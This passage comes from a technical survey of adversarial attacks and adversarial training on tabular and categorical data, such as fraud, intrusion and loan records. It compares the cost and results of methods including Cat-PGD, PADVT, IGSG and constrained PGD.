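| Relaxed | 77.5%, 6.64 s | 91.7%, 6.66 s | 94.6%, 6.54 s |
| **News** | | | |
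| Exhaustive | 67.4%, 21.9 s | 83.1%, 19,160 s | – |
| Greedy | 60.7%, 15.4 s | 74.5%, 15.7 s | 86.7%, 15.9 s |
| Gradient-guided exhaustive | 59.2%, 3.24 s | 79.2%, 7,551 s | – |
| Gradient-guided greedy | 41.3%, 0.39 s | 67.5%, 0.61 s | 72.3%, 0.86 s |
| Relaxed | 61.5%, 8.91 s | 79.6%, 9.06 s | 87.4%, 8.92 s |
| **Genes** | | | |
| Exhaustive | 75.8%, 1.02 s | 85.2%, 2.73 s | 90.9%, 8.25 s |
| Greedy | 74.4%, 0.91 s | 80.6%, 0.92 s | 83.7%, 0.93 s |
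| Gradient-guided exhaustive | 68.3%, 0.08 s | 77.1%, 0.92 s | 82.5%, 3.56 s |
| Gradient-guided greedy | 65.3%, 0.03 s | 74.8%, 0.04 s | 80.5%, 0.04 s |
| Relaxed | 71.8%, 1.62 s | 82.8%, 1.73 s | 84.7%, 1.39 s |

He and colleagues do not state whether each reported time covers one record or many, but the number of calls makes one record by far the most likely. On the intrusion data with two changes, 2,028 seconds for 1,238,669 calls is about 1.6 milliseconds per call, as is the greedy search's 38.1 seconds for 24,266 calls. That is a plausible time for one call to a small network. If the times covered a thousand records, each call would take less than two microseconds.

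The relaxed attack takes about the same time whatever the budget, whereas exhaustive search becomes impractical at three changes on the intrusion data. On the gene data, however, exhaustive search was faster and more successful than the relaxed attack for up to three changes. At five changes, it took six times as long as the relaxed attack, but its success rate was six points higher. Gradient-guided greedy search succeeded almost as often as the relaxed attack at five changes, in less than a thirtieth of the time. A fraud model whose mutable features are a device type and a card brand has even fewer combinations than the gene data, so exhaustive search may be practical.

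With one change allowed on the news data, the relaxed attack succeeded 47.3% of the time and exhaustive search only 41.2%, even though exhaustive search tries every possible change. This may be because success is counted differently. The relaxed attack draws 100 candidates and succeeds if any of them changes the prediction, while exhaustive search keeps only the candidate with the highest loss, which does not always change the prediction.

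A better search can also be fast without a relaxation. Bao and colleagues' method, FEAT, uses a gradient to shortlist the most influential features, then treats choosing among them as a multi-armed bandit problem, favouring features that have raised the wrong class's score while still trying some that it has rarely tested. After a few rounds, it computes a new shortlist. On the intrusion data with a budget of five changes, FEAT succeeded on 92% of records in an average of 0.28 seconds, while the greedy search that retries subsets took 136 seconds and succeeded on 80%. On health records with a budget of six, FEAT took 0.35 seconds and the greedy search took 482. But FEAT needs the model's gradients and confidence scores, so it can't attack a tree ensemble directly.

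### The cost of one training pass

A few seconds per record is acceptable for testing a model on a thousand rows, but training needs a new attack on every row in every pass, because an example that fooled the model earlier may no longer fool it after its weights change. Kireev and colleagues' graph search takes 1 to 10 seconds per example, which they judged impractical for training over many passes on about 100,000 rows. If rows were attacked one at a time, a single pass would take between 28 hours and 12 days, and twenty passes between 23 days and nearly eight months.

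The same calculation for other attacks gives these times.

| Attack | Time per example | One pass over 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search, Kireev and colleagues | 1–10 s | 28 hours to 12 days |
| Greedy, intrusion data, 5 changes | 43.2 s | 50 days |
| Relaxed, intrusion data, 5 changes | 6.54 s | 7.6 days |
| FEAT, intrusion data, 5 changes | 0.28 s | 7.8 hours |
| Gradient-guided greedy, gene data, 5 changes | 0.037 s | 1 hour |
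| PGD on CIFAR-10 images, including the weight updates | 0.0014 s | 2.3 minutes |

The last row comes from Pan and Yao's benchmark, where 100 passes over 50,000 images took 6,954 seconds. The hardware and models differ between rows, so only the large gaps are meaningful. Batching also lowers the image time, because a graphics processor attacks many images at once, while the other times appear to be for one record at a time.

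Batching is probably the main reason the relaxed attack is practical for training, since without it a pass takes 7.6 days, which is no better than graph search. The relaxed attack uses the same steps for every row, so He and colleagues' training algorithm attacks a whole batch in parallel. Graph search is harder to batch because it takes a different path for each row, but a defender can divide the rows among processors. With 100 processors working perfectly in parallel, a pass of graph search would take between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours.

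A narrower threat model also saves time. If only fraudulent payments need attacking and they make up 3% of the rows, a serial pass of graph search takes between 50 minutes and 8 hours.

### Sparse attacks are hard even on images

Attacks on tables tend to be sparse as well as discrete, meaning the attacker changes only a few features but can change each a lot. The attacker therefore has to choose which features to change, without the intermediate values that a gradient step would use. Sparse attacks on images involve only the problem of choosing features, because a pixel can still take almost any colour.

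Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change at most 20 pixels. An image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about $5\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 of them. The limit is also awkward for gradient methods, because averaging two permitted images can give one that is not permitted. If the two images change 20 pixels each and have no changed pixels in common, their average has 40 changed pixels.

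Training with a 20-step inner attack gave 36.2% robust accuracy against a strong set of sparse attacks, while training with a one-step attack gave 0.0%. Single-step training can also collapse under the usual 8/255 budget. A random start often helps in that setting, but it did not help with sparse attacks.

The one-step attack chose the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues scaled its changes down to between 10% and 80% of their original size. If the attack had found the right pixels but changed them too much, some of these smaller changes should have fooled the model. Accuracy never fell below 69%, although the strong attacks reduced it to zero by changing other pixels. Existing remedies that adjust the step size therefore do little for sparse attacks.

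Sparsity also makes the weight updates less stable. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst attack to a different set of pixels, which makes the weight gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new worst attacks. This distance can be much larger for sparse attacks than for small changes spread over all pixels. They measured a rougher loss surface even when the attacker could change only one pixel. Categorical features should cause similar jumps, for example when an update makes changing the card more harmful than changing the email domain.

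They smooth the loss by replacing the all-or-nothing label with a soft one, which spreads some probability over the other classes, and by training on a mixture of clean and attacked loss. The mixture alone reached only 2.6% robust accuracy, while soft labels alone reached 29.3%. Combining both and adding random noise to the training images reached 63.0% in 50 minutes with a one-step attack, and 65.5% in 5 hours 22 minutes with a 20-step attack. Clean accuracy was about 82% in both cases. The best 20-step method without these additions had 89.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% robust accuracy. One-step training can therefore work against sparse attacks when the inputs are continuous, but training on tabular data also requires a way to take a gradient step between categories.

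## Training neural networks on categorical features

Image attacks often leave categories unchanged when run directly on one-hot encoded rows. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that on mostly categorical data, such as the Adult census set, where 99 of the 105 encoded features are categorical, several gradient attacks changed 72 to 99 percent of the numerical features but at most 1 percent of the categorical ones. Only PGD consistently changed categories, altering about half of the categorical features on every dataset. A network trained against the other attacks would learn to resist changes to a payment's amount, but would learn almost nothing about resisting changes to the email domain.

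An attack can also change categorical features into values that don't represent any category. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the HopSkipJump attack altered 1,000 records with a one-hot State feature. The entries for that feature should add up to 1,000, but values in them reached 247,739. A modified version of the attack kept the encoding valid and took little extra time.

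The attack used during adversarial training on categorical data needs to move between categories while staying close to records that could exist. Cat-PGD does this by moving through blends of categories, while PADVT searches over the probability of choosing each category. IGSG penalises the network for being sensitive to individual features instead of running an attack.

### One step of Cat-PGD

Kireev and colleagues replace each one-hot vector with a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. With three email domains, the permitted lists form a triangle with the real domains at its corners. This triangle is a simplex, the smallest convex shape that contains the one-hot vectors (their convex hull). The network multiplies the weights by its embedding matrix $Q$, so equal weights on two domains give the midpoint between their embeddings. The network can compute a loss and a gradient there,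 even though no real payment has a mixture of two domains.

For a record with one-hot encoding $\bar x$, the inner attack looks for the blend $\tilde x'$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde x'}\; L\big(f(Q\tilde x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x'_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_j \tilde x_i'^{\,j}=1\;\text{ for every feature } i,\;\; \sum_{i,j} w_i^j\,\big|\tilde x_i'^{\,j}-\bar x_i^{\,j}\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

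where $w_i^j$ is the price of moving feature $i$ from its current value to value $j$. Each step follows the gradient itself, not just its sign as in the image version of PGD. The result usually breaks both constraints: its weights no longer add up to 1, and it costs too much. Correcting one of these problems can bring back the other, so Cat-PGD alternates between two projections, one onto the simplices and one onto the set of affordable changes.

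Suppose a fraudster has a gmail.com address and a budget of $25. A yahoo.com address costs $0.12 and an earthlink.net address costs $50. The record starts at (1, 0, 0), in the order gmail, yahoo, earthlink. If the gradient step adds (−0.8, 0.3, 0.8), the result is (0.2, 0.3, 0.8). These weights add up to 1.3 and cost about $40.

The simplex projection subtracts 0.1 from each weight, giving (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which costs $35.02. (If a weight would go negative, the projection sets it to zero and takes more from the others.) The cost projection then shrinks each purchase in proportion to its price, so nearly all of the reduction falls on earthlink. The attack is now within budget, but the weights add up to only 0.80, which the next round has to correct.

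| Round | After simplex projection | After cost projection | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100, 0.200, 0.700 | 0.100, 0.200, 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.167, 0.267, 0.567 | 0.167, 0.266, 0.499 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.189, 0.289, 0.522 | 0.189, 0.289, 0.499 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.201, 0.300, 0.499 | 0.201, 0.300, 0.499 | 1.00 |

Cat-PGD uses Dykstra's algorithm for this alternation. The algorithm records how far each projection moved the point and adds that movement back before the next projection onto the same set. This makes it converge to the permitted point nearest to the gradient step, whereas plain alternation can settle on a permitted point further away. (In this small example both end at the same place, because no weight reaches zero.)

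Kireev and colleagues take 20 gradient steps, each followed by 20 rounds of projection. By the count used earlier for images, an update with 20 steps takes $2\times20+3=43$ units of computation, about 14 times the 3 units for an ordinary update, not counting the projections. But a graphics processor can run the attack on a whole batch at once.

### An attacker with half an email address

The attack in the example ends with half its weight on earthlink.net, but a fraudster with $25 can't buy half of a $50 address. Cat-PGD doesn't round the blend to a real record, so the network trains on a payment that nobody could make.

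The weights can also be read as probabilities. Someone who buys the $50 address for half of their payments spends $25 per payment on average, so the relaxed budget limits average spending, while the original budget limits spending on each payment. Some fraud rings may well budget by the average, but each of their payments would still carry one real address, and the network's loss on a blend of two addresses can differ from its average loss on the two.

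If the inner attack always found the worst point, the relaxation would only make training too cautious. Every record the attacker is allowed to produce is also a permitted blend, so a network that withstands all the blends also withstands all the real attacks.

The drawback of this caution is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a switch from gmail to yahoo lowers a payment's fraud score by 0.8, and a switch to earthlink lowers it by 2. With $25, the real attacker can afford only the switch to yahoo. The relaxed attacker can put just under half of the weight on earthlink and the rest on yahoo, which lowers the score by 1.4. If a fraudulent payment has a score of 1.0, the real attacker can't get it past the model, but the relaxed attack lowers its score to −0.4, and training treats it as a failure.

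Training is also partly misdirected here. To repair the supposed failure, it reduces the model's weights on both the yahoo and earthlink domains about equally. Relying less on yahoo helps against real fraud, but the lower weight on earthlink discards a sign of honesty that an attacker with a $25 budget cannot fake.

With a neural network, the attack can also miss real threats. PGD follows the local slope, so if the loss first falls on the way from gmail to yahoo and rises only near the end, it may never reach the real yahoo record. The guarantee for the larger set relies on the attack finding the maximum, which it may not do in twenty gradient steps.

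A defender could easily close part of the gap by deleting every value whose price alone exceeds the budget. Kireev and colleagues describe their convex hull as the tightest convex relaxation of the one-hot vectors, which is true before the budget applies. With $25, however, the attacker can afford only gmail and yahoo addresses, and the smallest convex set containing those two gives earthlink no weight. In the linear example, the relaxed attacker could then lower the score by 0.8, the same amount as the real attacker.

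The same deletion would rule out impossible changes. Kireev and colleagues cap all prices at $10,000 to avoid numerical problems, so an attacker with $100 can put 1 percent of the weight on a domain that accepts no new users. But deleting values would not close the gap when several features share a budget. With $60, the relaxed attacker can buy the earthlink address outright and spend the remaining $10 on 40 percent of a $25 stolen card.

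### Results on fraud data

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, and attacked it with graph search, which tries only real records within the budget. Their results therefore measure robustness to real attackers, regardless of the blends used in training. They used three datasets, IEEE-CIS (online payments), BAF (bank account applications) and Credit (simulated card purchases), each rebalanced to contain equal numbers of honest and fraudulent records.

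| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training: clean, robust accuracy (%) | Cat-PGD: clean, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 79.0, 40.1 | 74.9, 72.6 |
| BAF, $1 | 75.5, 48.3 | 70.9, 70.4 |
| Credit, $100 | 83.1, 70.6 | 72.8, 72.6 |

The undefended network on IEEE-CIS had a robust accuracy of 40.1%, but it probably missed nearly all of the attacked fraud. The attacker alters only fraudulent records, so a network that misses every one of them can still classify the legitimate half of the data correctly. Cat-PGD raised the network's robust accuracy by 32.5 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 4.1 points, which compares well with the losses on CIFAR-10.

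On Credit, robust training lowered the network's clean accuracy by 10.3 points and raised its robust accuracy by only 2.0, a trade a bank would be unlikely to accept. The relaxation may be partly responsible. One of the features the attacker can change is the city of the purchase, which costs $0.10 per kilometre of travel, so a real attacker with $100 can go 1,000 kilometres. The relaxed attacker can also put half of the weight on a city 2,000 kilometres away, or a quarter on one 4,000 kilometres away, so almost no city remains reliable evidence. Kireev and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find a method that lost less clean accuracy. An ordinarily trained TabNet that took only its embeddings from robust training reached 82.1% clean and 71.5% robust accuracy on Credit.

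Cat-PGD gave higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2022 method of Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso on all three datasets and at every budget tested, which ranged from $0.10 to $100 on IEEE-CIS. The gain was larger for clean accuracy. The 2022 method allows any non-negative weights, so an attacker can keep a gmail address at full weight and also add a yahoo address at full weight. It also charges one flat price per feature. Because the methods differ in both respects, the curves do not separate the effect of the simplices from that of the better prices.

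These results don't include a network trained without the mutable features, which is the comparison that matters most to a practitioner. In the 2022 paper, removing those features from IEEE-CIS lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points and made the assumed attacks impossible. With Cat-PGD, robust accuracy is 6.4 points below the clean accuracy of the ordinary network. The two differences are only roughly comparable because the experiments used different models and prepared the data differently, but they are close enough that the simpler model is worth training too for anyone considering Cat-PGD.

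Kireev and colleagues do not report how long a whole network takes to train. A related procedure, which uses the same attack to train only the embeddings, took 9.5 minutes on IEEE-CIS and just over 3 minutes on each of the other datasets, on a single consumer graphics card. Training a whole network probably takes longer, because they trained the IEEE-CIS networks for up to 400 passes over the data, but it should still be far faster than training with graph search.

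### Overfitting on payment data

More passes did not always help. With a budget of $100 on IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues recorded the following robust accuracy on test data.

| Passes over the data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 51.5 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 53.4 | 52.1 |

A model that labeled every payment fraudulent would score 50% on this test, so by pass 30 adversarial training had lost most of its benefit. The same problem appeared on Credit at large budgets.

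Kireev and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, but it is closer to robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving against attacks on its training records while getting worse against attacks on new ones. On images, catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse during single-step training. Here the inner attack had 20 steps, and robust accuracy fell by 8 points over five passes and then by about one more over the next ten.

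Telling the two apart requires attacking the training records as well, because accuracy on test records can't distinguish them. If the network resists graph search on training records but not on test records, it has memorised its training data. If it resists Cat-PGD on the training records but not graph search, the inner attack has stopped finding harmful changes, as in catastrophic overfitting. The gap between blends and real records would then be a plausible cause.

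Kireev and colleagues responded by training for fewer passes. Choosing when to stop requires a separate set of records, because choosing by test scores makes the final result look better than it is. It also requires a strong attack. A graph search on 1,000 held-out frauds takes 17 minutes to 2.8 hours when run serially, so a defender would check at most once every few passes.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025) notes that earlier work on images also used soft labels, and losses that balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy, to reduce robust overfitting. Both are easy to add to Cat-PGD, but Kireev and colleagues report only the shorter training as a remedy.

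### Searching over probabilities

*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the published version of the relaxed attack whose speed He and colleagues compared with discrete searches, and PADVT, the training method built on it. For each feature $i$, the attack keeps a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over the possible values. It adjusts these distributions until records drawn from them have a high loss on average and rarely differ from the original in more than the permitted number of features.

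The draws are random choices, which have no gradient, so the attack uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise $g_j$ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability. Picking the category with the largest total is exactly equivalent to drawing from $\pi_i$. Gumbel-Softmax replaces this hard choice with a soft one,

$$x'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_{ij}+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((\log\pi_{ik}+g_k)/\tau\big)},$$

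where the temperature $\tau$ determines how soft it is. Since the randomness is all in $g$, the gradient can pass through this formula to the probabilities.

For example, suppose gmail, yahoo and earthlink have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.26, −0.11 and −2.60, so this draw picks yahoo, which has the highest total. At temperature 1, the network receives the blend (0.44, 0.51, 0.04). At 0.1 it receives (0.19, 0.81, 0.00), and at 0.01 it receives yahoo almost exactly.

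Lowering the temperature therefore closes the gap between blends and real records. Cat-PGD has no equivalent setting. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) uses the same method to choose among components of a perturbation distribution and proves that the error shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. But at a very low temperature the output barely responds to small changes in the probabilities, so the gradient is usually close to zero and occasionally huge. Users therefore have to choose an intermediate temperature.

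The limit on changed features needs a relaxation as well, because a count has no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues replace it with the cross-entropy between the original record and the distributions, and penalise the attack when the total exceeds a threshold $\zeta$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\,L\big(f(x'),y\big)-\lambda\Big[\sum_i -\log \pi_{i,x_i}-\zeta\Big]^+ .$$

Here $\pi_{i,x_i}$ is the probability that feature $i$ keeps its original value, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the attack exceeds the threshold and falls when it stays below it.

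This sum is a rather poor count of changes. Because the features are drawn independently, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that nothing changes. One feature that changes with 99% probability adds 4.6 to the sum, and one that changes with 99.9% probability adds 6.9, although about one feature has changed in either case. If the threshold applies to the sum as written, the largest value that Xu and colleagues tried in training, 0.4, would leave at least 67% of draws unaltered. Their code probably uses another scale, such as an average over the words of a text. Anyone applying the method to a table should therefore draw some records and count how many features changed, rather than copy their threshold.

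These approximations are harmless when testing a model, because the attack draws candidates at several thresholds and counts a success only if a candidate within the true limit fools the model. The published version succeeded on 96.6% of intrusion records with five changes allowed, slightly more than in the 2022 version, but took about twice as long.

PADVT runs this attack on each batch, draws several altered records from each distribution and updates the network on them. Xu and colleagues report running times for the attack but not for training. Each attack step averages the gradient over several noisy draws. With 10 draws and 20 steps, for example, the attack would need 200 forward and 200 backward passes, ten times as many as Cat-PGD.

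### How well PADVT defends

Xu and colleagues' attack experiments include intrusion reports and gene fragments, but they tested their defence, PADVT, only on text, so there are no results for it on tabular data in the paper. They say they left out the intrusion and gene datasets because each has no more than 1,000 samples, but the paper also gives their sizes as 242,467 and 3,190.

The texts were news articles, where the attacker swaps characters, and IMDB film reviews, where the attacker replaces words with synonyms. In the table below, robust accuracy is accuracy under the exhaustive search, the attack that lowered accuracy the most for every model shown. The IMDB figures are for an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word.

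| Training method | News: clean, robust accuracy (%) | IMDB: clean, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3, 16.9 | 84.5, 5.1 |
| Hot-Flip | 86.0, 35.7 | 82.6, 24.8 |
| PGD around the word embeddings | – | 67.5, 20.3 |
| ASCC | – | 82.2, 65.3 |
| PADVT | 85.4, 49.4 | 81.4, 62.7 |

Hot-Flip uses one gradient to estimate which substitution would raise the loss most. On the news data, PADVT beat it by nearly 14 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy. On IMDB, ASCC, a defence designed for word embeddings, did slightly better than PADVT on both robust and clean accuracy. But ASCC depends on similar words having similar embeddings, and similar card brands or device types may not have them.

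PADVT's own attack left 50.5% accuracy on the news data, and the exhaustive search was only slightly more damaging. This is a good sign that the network had not merely learned to resist the attack it trained on. Xu and colleagues also tried the TRADES loss, which raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by the same amount.

The threshold $\zeta$ sets how much clean accuracy to give up. For the LSTM on IMDB, a threshold of 0.1 gave 83.9% clean and 58.7% robust accuracy, and 0.4 gave 81.6% and 62.2%. Xu and colleagues judge 0.4 a good balance, but many users would do better to stop at 0.1. Compared with ordinary training, 0.1, the lowest threshold, raised robust accuracy by more than 53 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Increasing the threshold to 0.4 added 3.5 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3.

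A gain that large from such a low threshold is surprising, and the starting model may partly explain it. The published algorithm lists a clean model among its inputs, but its first line starts from a "pre-trained robust model". If the experiments also started from a robust model, some of the robustness was there before PADVT began.

Raising the threshold also did not help against every attack. Under a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts, a convolutional network's error rate rose from 29.6% at a threshold of 0.1 to 32.7% at 0.2, and was still 28.5% at 0.4.

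The method's penalty could use a cost matrix instead of counting changes. It would then apply to the expected cost, $\sum_{i,k}\pi_{ik}\,C_i^{jk}$, where $j$ is the current value of feature $i$. Cat-PGD limits the same quantity. The altered records would be close to real ones, at least at a low temperature, though some draws would still exceed the budget. This combination would suit fraud data better than either method does now, but neither paper proposes it or compares the two methods.

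### Training without an attack

Both methods still pay for an inner attack on every batch. An older idea is to make the network less sensitive to its input directly, by adding the size of the input gradient to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\big\|.$$

If the gradient is small, a small change to the input can't raise the loss by much. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) describes penalizing the gradient as an explicit way to smooth the loss around each example, which adversarial training does implicitly.

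The penalty takes much less computation than a 20-step attack. Training with it requires the gradient of a gradient, which slightly more than doubled the time per batch in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids that second differentiation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its method took only 50 percent more time than ordinary training and gave robustness competitive with adversarial training.

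These results are for small changes to pixels, but a change of category is a large, discrete change to the input. Suppose a network's fraud probability depends on one entry $x$ of a one-hot vector as $1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.5)})$. At $x=1$ the slope is only 0.07, so a gradient penalty would have little effect. Yet changing the entry from 1 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.007.

Integrated gradients catch this kind of dependence. They add up the gradient along the whole path from a reference input $b$ to the actual input:

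$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

With a reference value of 0, the integrated gradient in the example is 0.987, the full size of the drop. *Robusta* (2021), a method for selecting features, uses the average input as its reference. According to its theorem, keeping integrated gradients stable under attack is equivalent to adversarial training with the same limit on every entry. This is more encouraging for images than for categories, where an equal limit either forbids every switch or allows all of them.

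*Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to categorical features. Its measure, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG), covers the classifier's sensitivity to each feature and the shape of its decision boundary, both of which the paper's theory connects to the risk of attack. A smoothed gradient is generally an average of gradients over randomly altered copies of an input, which is less erratic than the gradient at a single point. Zhou and colleagues use IGSG to score trained networks and as a penalty during training, so that no single feature can change the prediction too easily.

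Across categorical datasets from several fields, networks trained with the penalty had robust accuracy 0.4 to 12.2 points higher on average than the leading robust training methods. The advantage was largest on data with many dimensions, probably because the penalty doesn't require a search through combinations of changes, and an inner attack is most likely to miss the worst combination on such data. Where the gain is near 0.4 points, the benefit would be less computation and simpler training rather than more robustness.

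Training without an attack also requires no perturbation set. A defender can therefore use a sensitivity penalty without knowing what a change costs, and a fall in the price of stolen cards doesn't make the training obsolete. But a penalty on all categorical features discourages the network from using the ones that attackers can't change. This would probably reduce accuracy on IEEE-CIS, where an earthlink.net address is useful because it is expensive. A natural remedy would be a larger penalty on features that cost an attacker less to change.

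Small gradients can also cause a gradient-based test to miss a model's weaknesses. The 2019 work on images checked for this by testing its models with gradient-free attacks. For categorical data, graph search or an exhaustive search over a few features serves the same purpose. Such a test is especially important for a model trained with a sensitivity penalty.

### Attacks and training since 2025

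Much of the newer work improves the attacks. *CaFA* (2025) requires altered records to keep a valid one-hot encoding, which rules out fractional category values. It does not include prices for changing individual features. Instead, it minimises how far each feature moves and how many features change, on the assumption that smaller changes to fewer features will cost the attacker less.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) avoids one-hot vectors during the search by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short list of real numbers and can turn such a list back into a row. The attack searches over these lists, which represent categorical and numerical features in one continuous space, and nearby points tend to decode into plausible combinations of features. As an inner attack for fraud detection, this would have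 the drawback that the distance between two lists doesn't measure what the attacker would pay, so two attacks of the same length could cost $0.12 and $50.

*DeepTrust* (2025), a system for detecting Android malware, adapts free adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, to binary features. The perturbation starts at zero and accumulates discrete changes during training, so the network trains on valid 0/1 vectors with no relaxation gap.

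This is simpler for a feature with two values than for one with many. A feature at 0 can only become 1, so the sign of its gradient is enough to estimate whether the flip would raise the loss. An email domain can change to many other values, and each switch turns one entry off and another on. A single backward pass can still rank these switches, because the estimated effect of switching from value $j$ to value $k$ is the gradient at $k$ minus the gradient at $j$, as in HotFlip. A trainer could discard the switches that cost too much and apply the best of the rest. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two categories. In the fraud example above, it would have predicted a drop of 0.07 when the actual drop was 0.987.

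## Handling numerical features and rules that link columns

The methods above swap one category for another. A loan application also contains amounts, rates and counts, and fixed rules link some of these columns. Gradients are more useful for numbers than for categories because an amount can change a little at a time, but every new value has to be consistent with the rest of the record.

### What mixed-type records add

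Numerical features come in different units, so a distance limit is meaningful only once they share a common scale. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021). Their later benchmark, TabularBench, allows an $L_2$ distance of 0.5. If loan amounts run from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars, an attacker who changes nothing else can move the amount by 19,500 dollars, half its range. Switching a category changes two one-hot entries, a distance of about 1.41. If the benchmark measures distance on the one-hot encoding, no attack within the limit can switch a category, and the benchmark's results describe only attacks on numerical features.

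The altered value also has to be of the right type. The number of dots in a web address is a whole number, so an attack that produces 3.4 has to round it to 3, and the model may then classify the address correctly again.

Rules that link columns are harder to satisfy. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $T$:

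$$I=\frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack changes only the amount, to $9,500, the record becomes impossible, because the instalment should then be $315.54. Other rules are simpler, such as that a hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it. In an example from *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The paper assumes that the system checks such rules and rejects any record that breaks one, so an attack that produces such a record fails whatever the model would have predicted.

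Obeying the rules may not be enough if a person looks at the record. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish feasibility, which means obeying the rules, from plausibility, which means looking right to an expert. For example, a higher stated income can be within the permitted range and still not fit the applicant's declared expenses. The attacks below limit the distance between the original and altered records, but otherwise deal only with feasibility.

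### Binning numbers or attacking them directly

One way to handle numbers is to turn them into categories, so that a single method covers the whole record. Kireev and colleagues do this with ten bins per feature. But if the model receives only the bins, it loses the differences within them. Its output can also change when an amount goes from $199 to $201, if a bin ends at $200.

Bins also make formulas hard to enforce. If one bin holds loans of $10,000 to $12,000, the correct instalment over 36 months at 1% a month could be anything from $332.14 to $398.57. An attack that works with bins can check only whether some combination of values in those bins satisfies the formula.

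Attacking the numbers directly keeps this precision and lets the attack follow gradients, but it requires a common scale, rounding and some way to enforce the rules. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Romano and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its search tries a grid of values for each numerical feature, while the model receives the exact value. This suits models without gradients, and a finer grid brings the search closer to a direct attack but requires more model calls. None of these papers compares binning with direct attacks on the same data. Binning seems reasonable where every change has a price and few formulas link the columns, and a direct attack seems reasonable where many formulas do.

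### Penalties and repairs

Constrained PGD (CPGD), from the 2021 framework, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $a=b$ | The absolute difference between $a$ and $b$ |
| $a$ must come from a list | The distance from $a$ to the nearest value on the list |
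| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

An applicant with 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of 2 (before rescaling). CPGD then follows the gradient of the loss minus all the penalties:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x+\delta,\omega),$$

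where $\Omega$ is the set of rules. Simonetto and colleagues compared it with plain PGD, with PGD followed by a solver that looks for a nearby valid record, and with a genetic search called MOEVA. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack obeyed the rules, fooled a neural network, or did both at once.

| Attack | Loans: valid, fooled, both (%) | Botnet traffic: valid, fooled, both (%) |
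|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0, 22.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 100, 0.0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4, 0.0, 0.0 | 100, 0.0, 0.0 |
| CPGD | 61.7, 22.0, 9.9 | 0.0, 17.6, 0.0 |
| MOEVA | 100, 99.9, 97.5 | 100, 100, 100 |

Repairing the record with a solver only at the end doesn't work, because the solver's changes undo the attack. The penalties help a little on the loan data but fail on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to the gradients of the botnet data's 360 penalties, which can point in different or even opposite directions.

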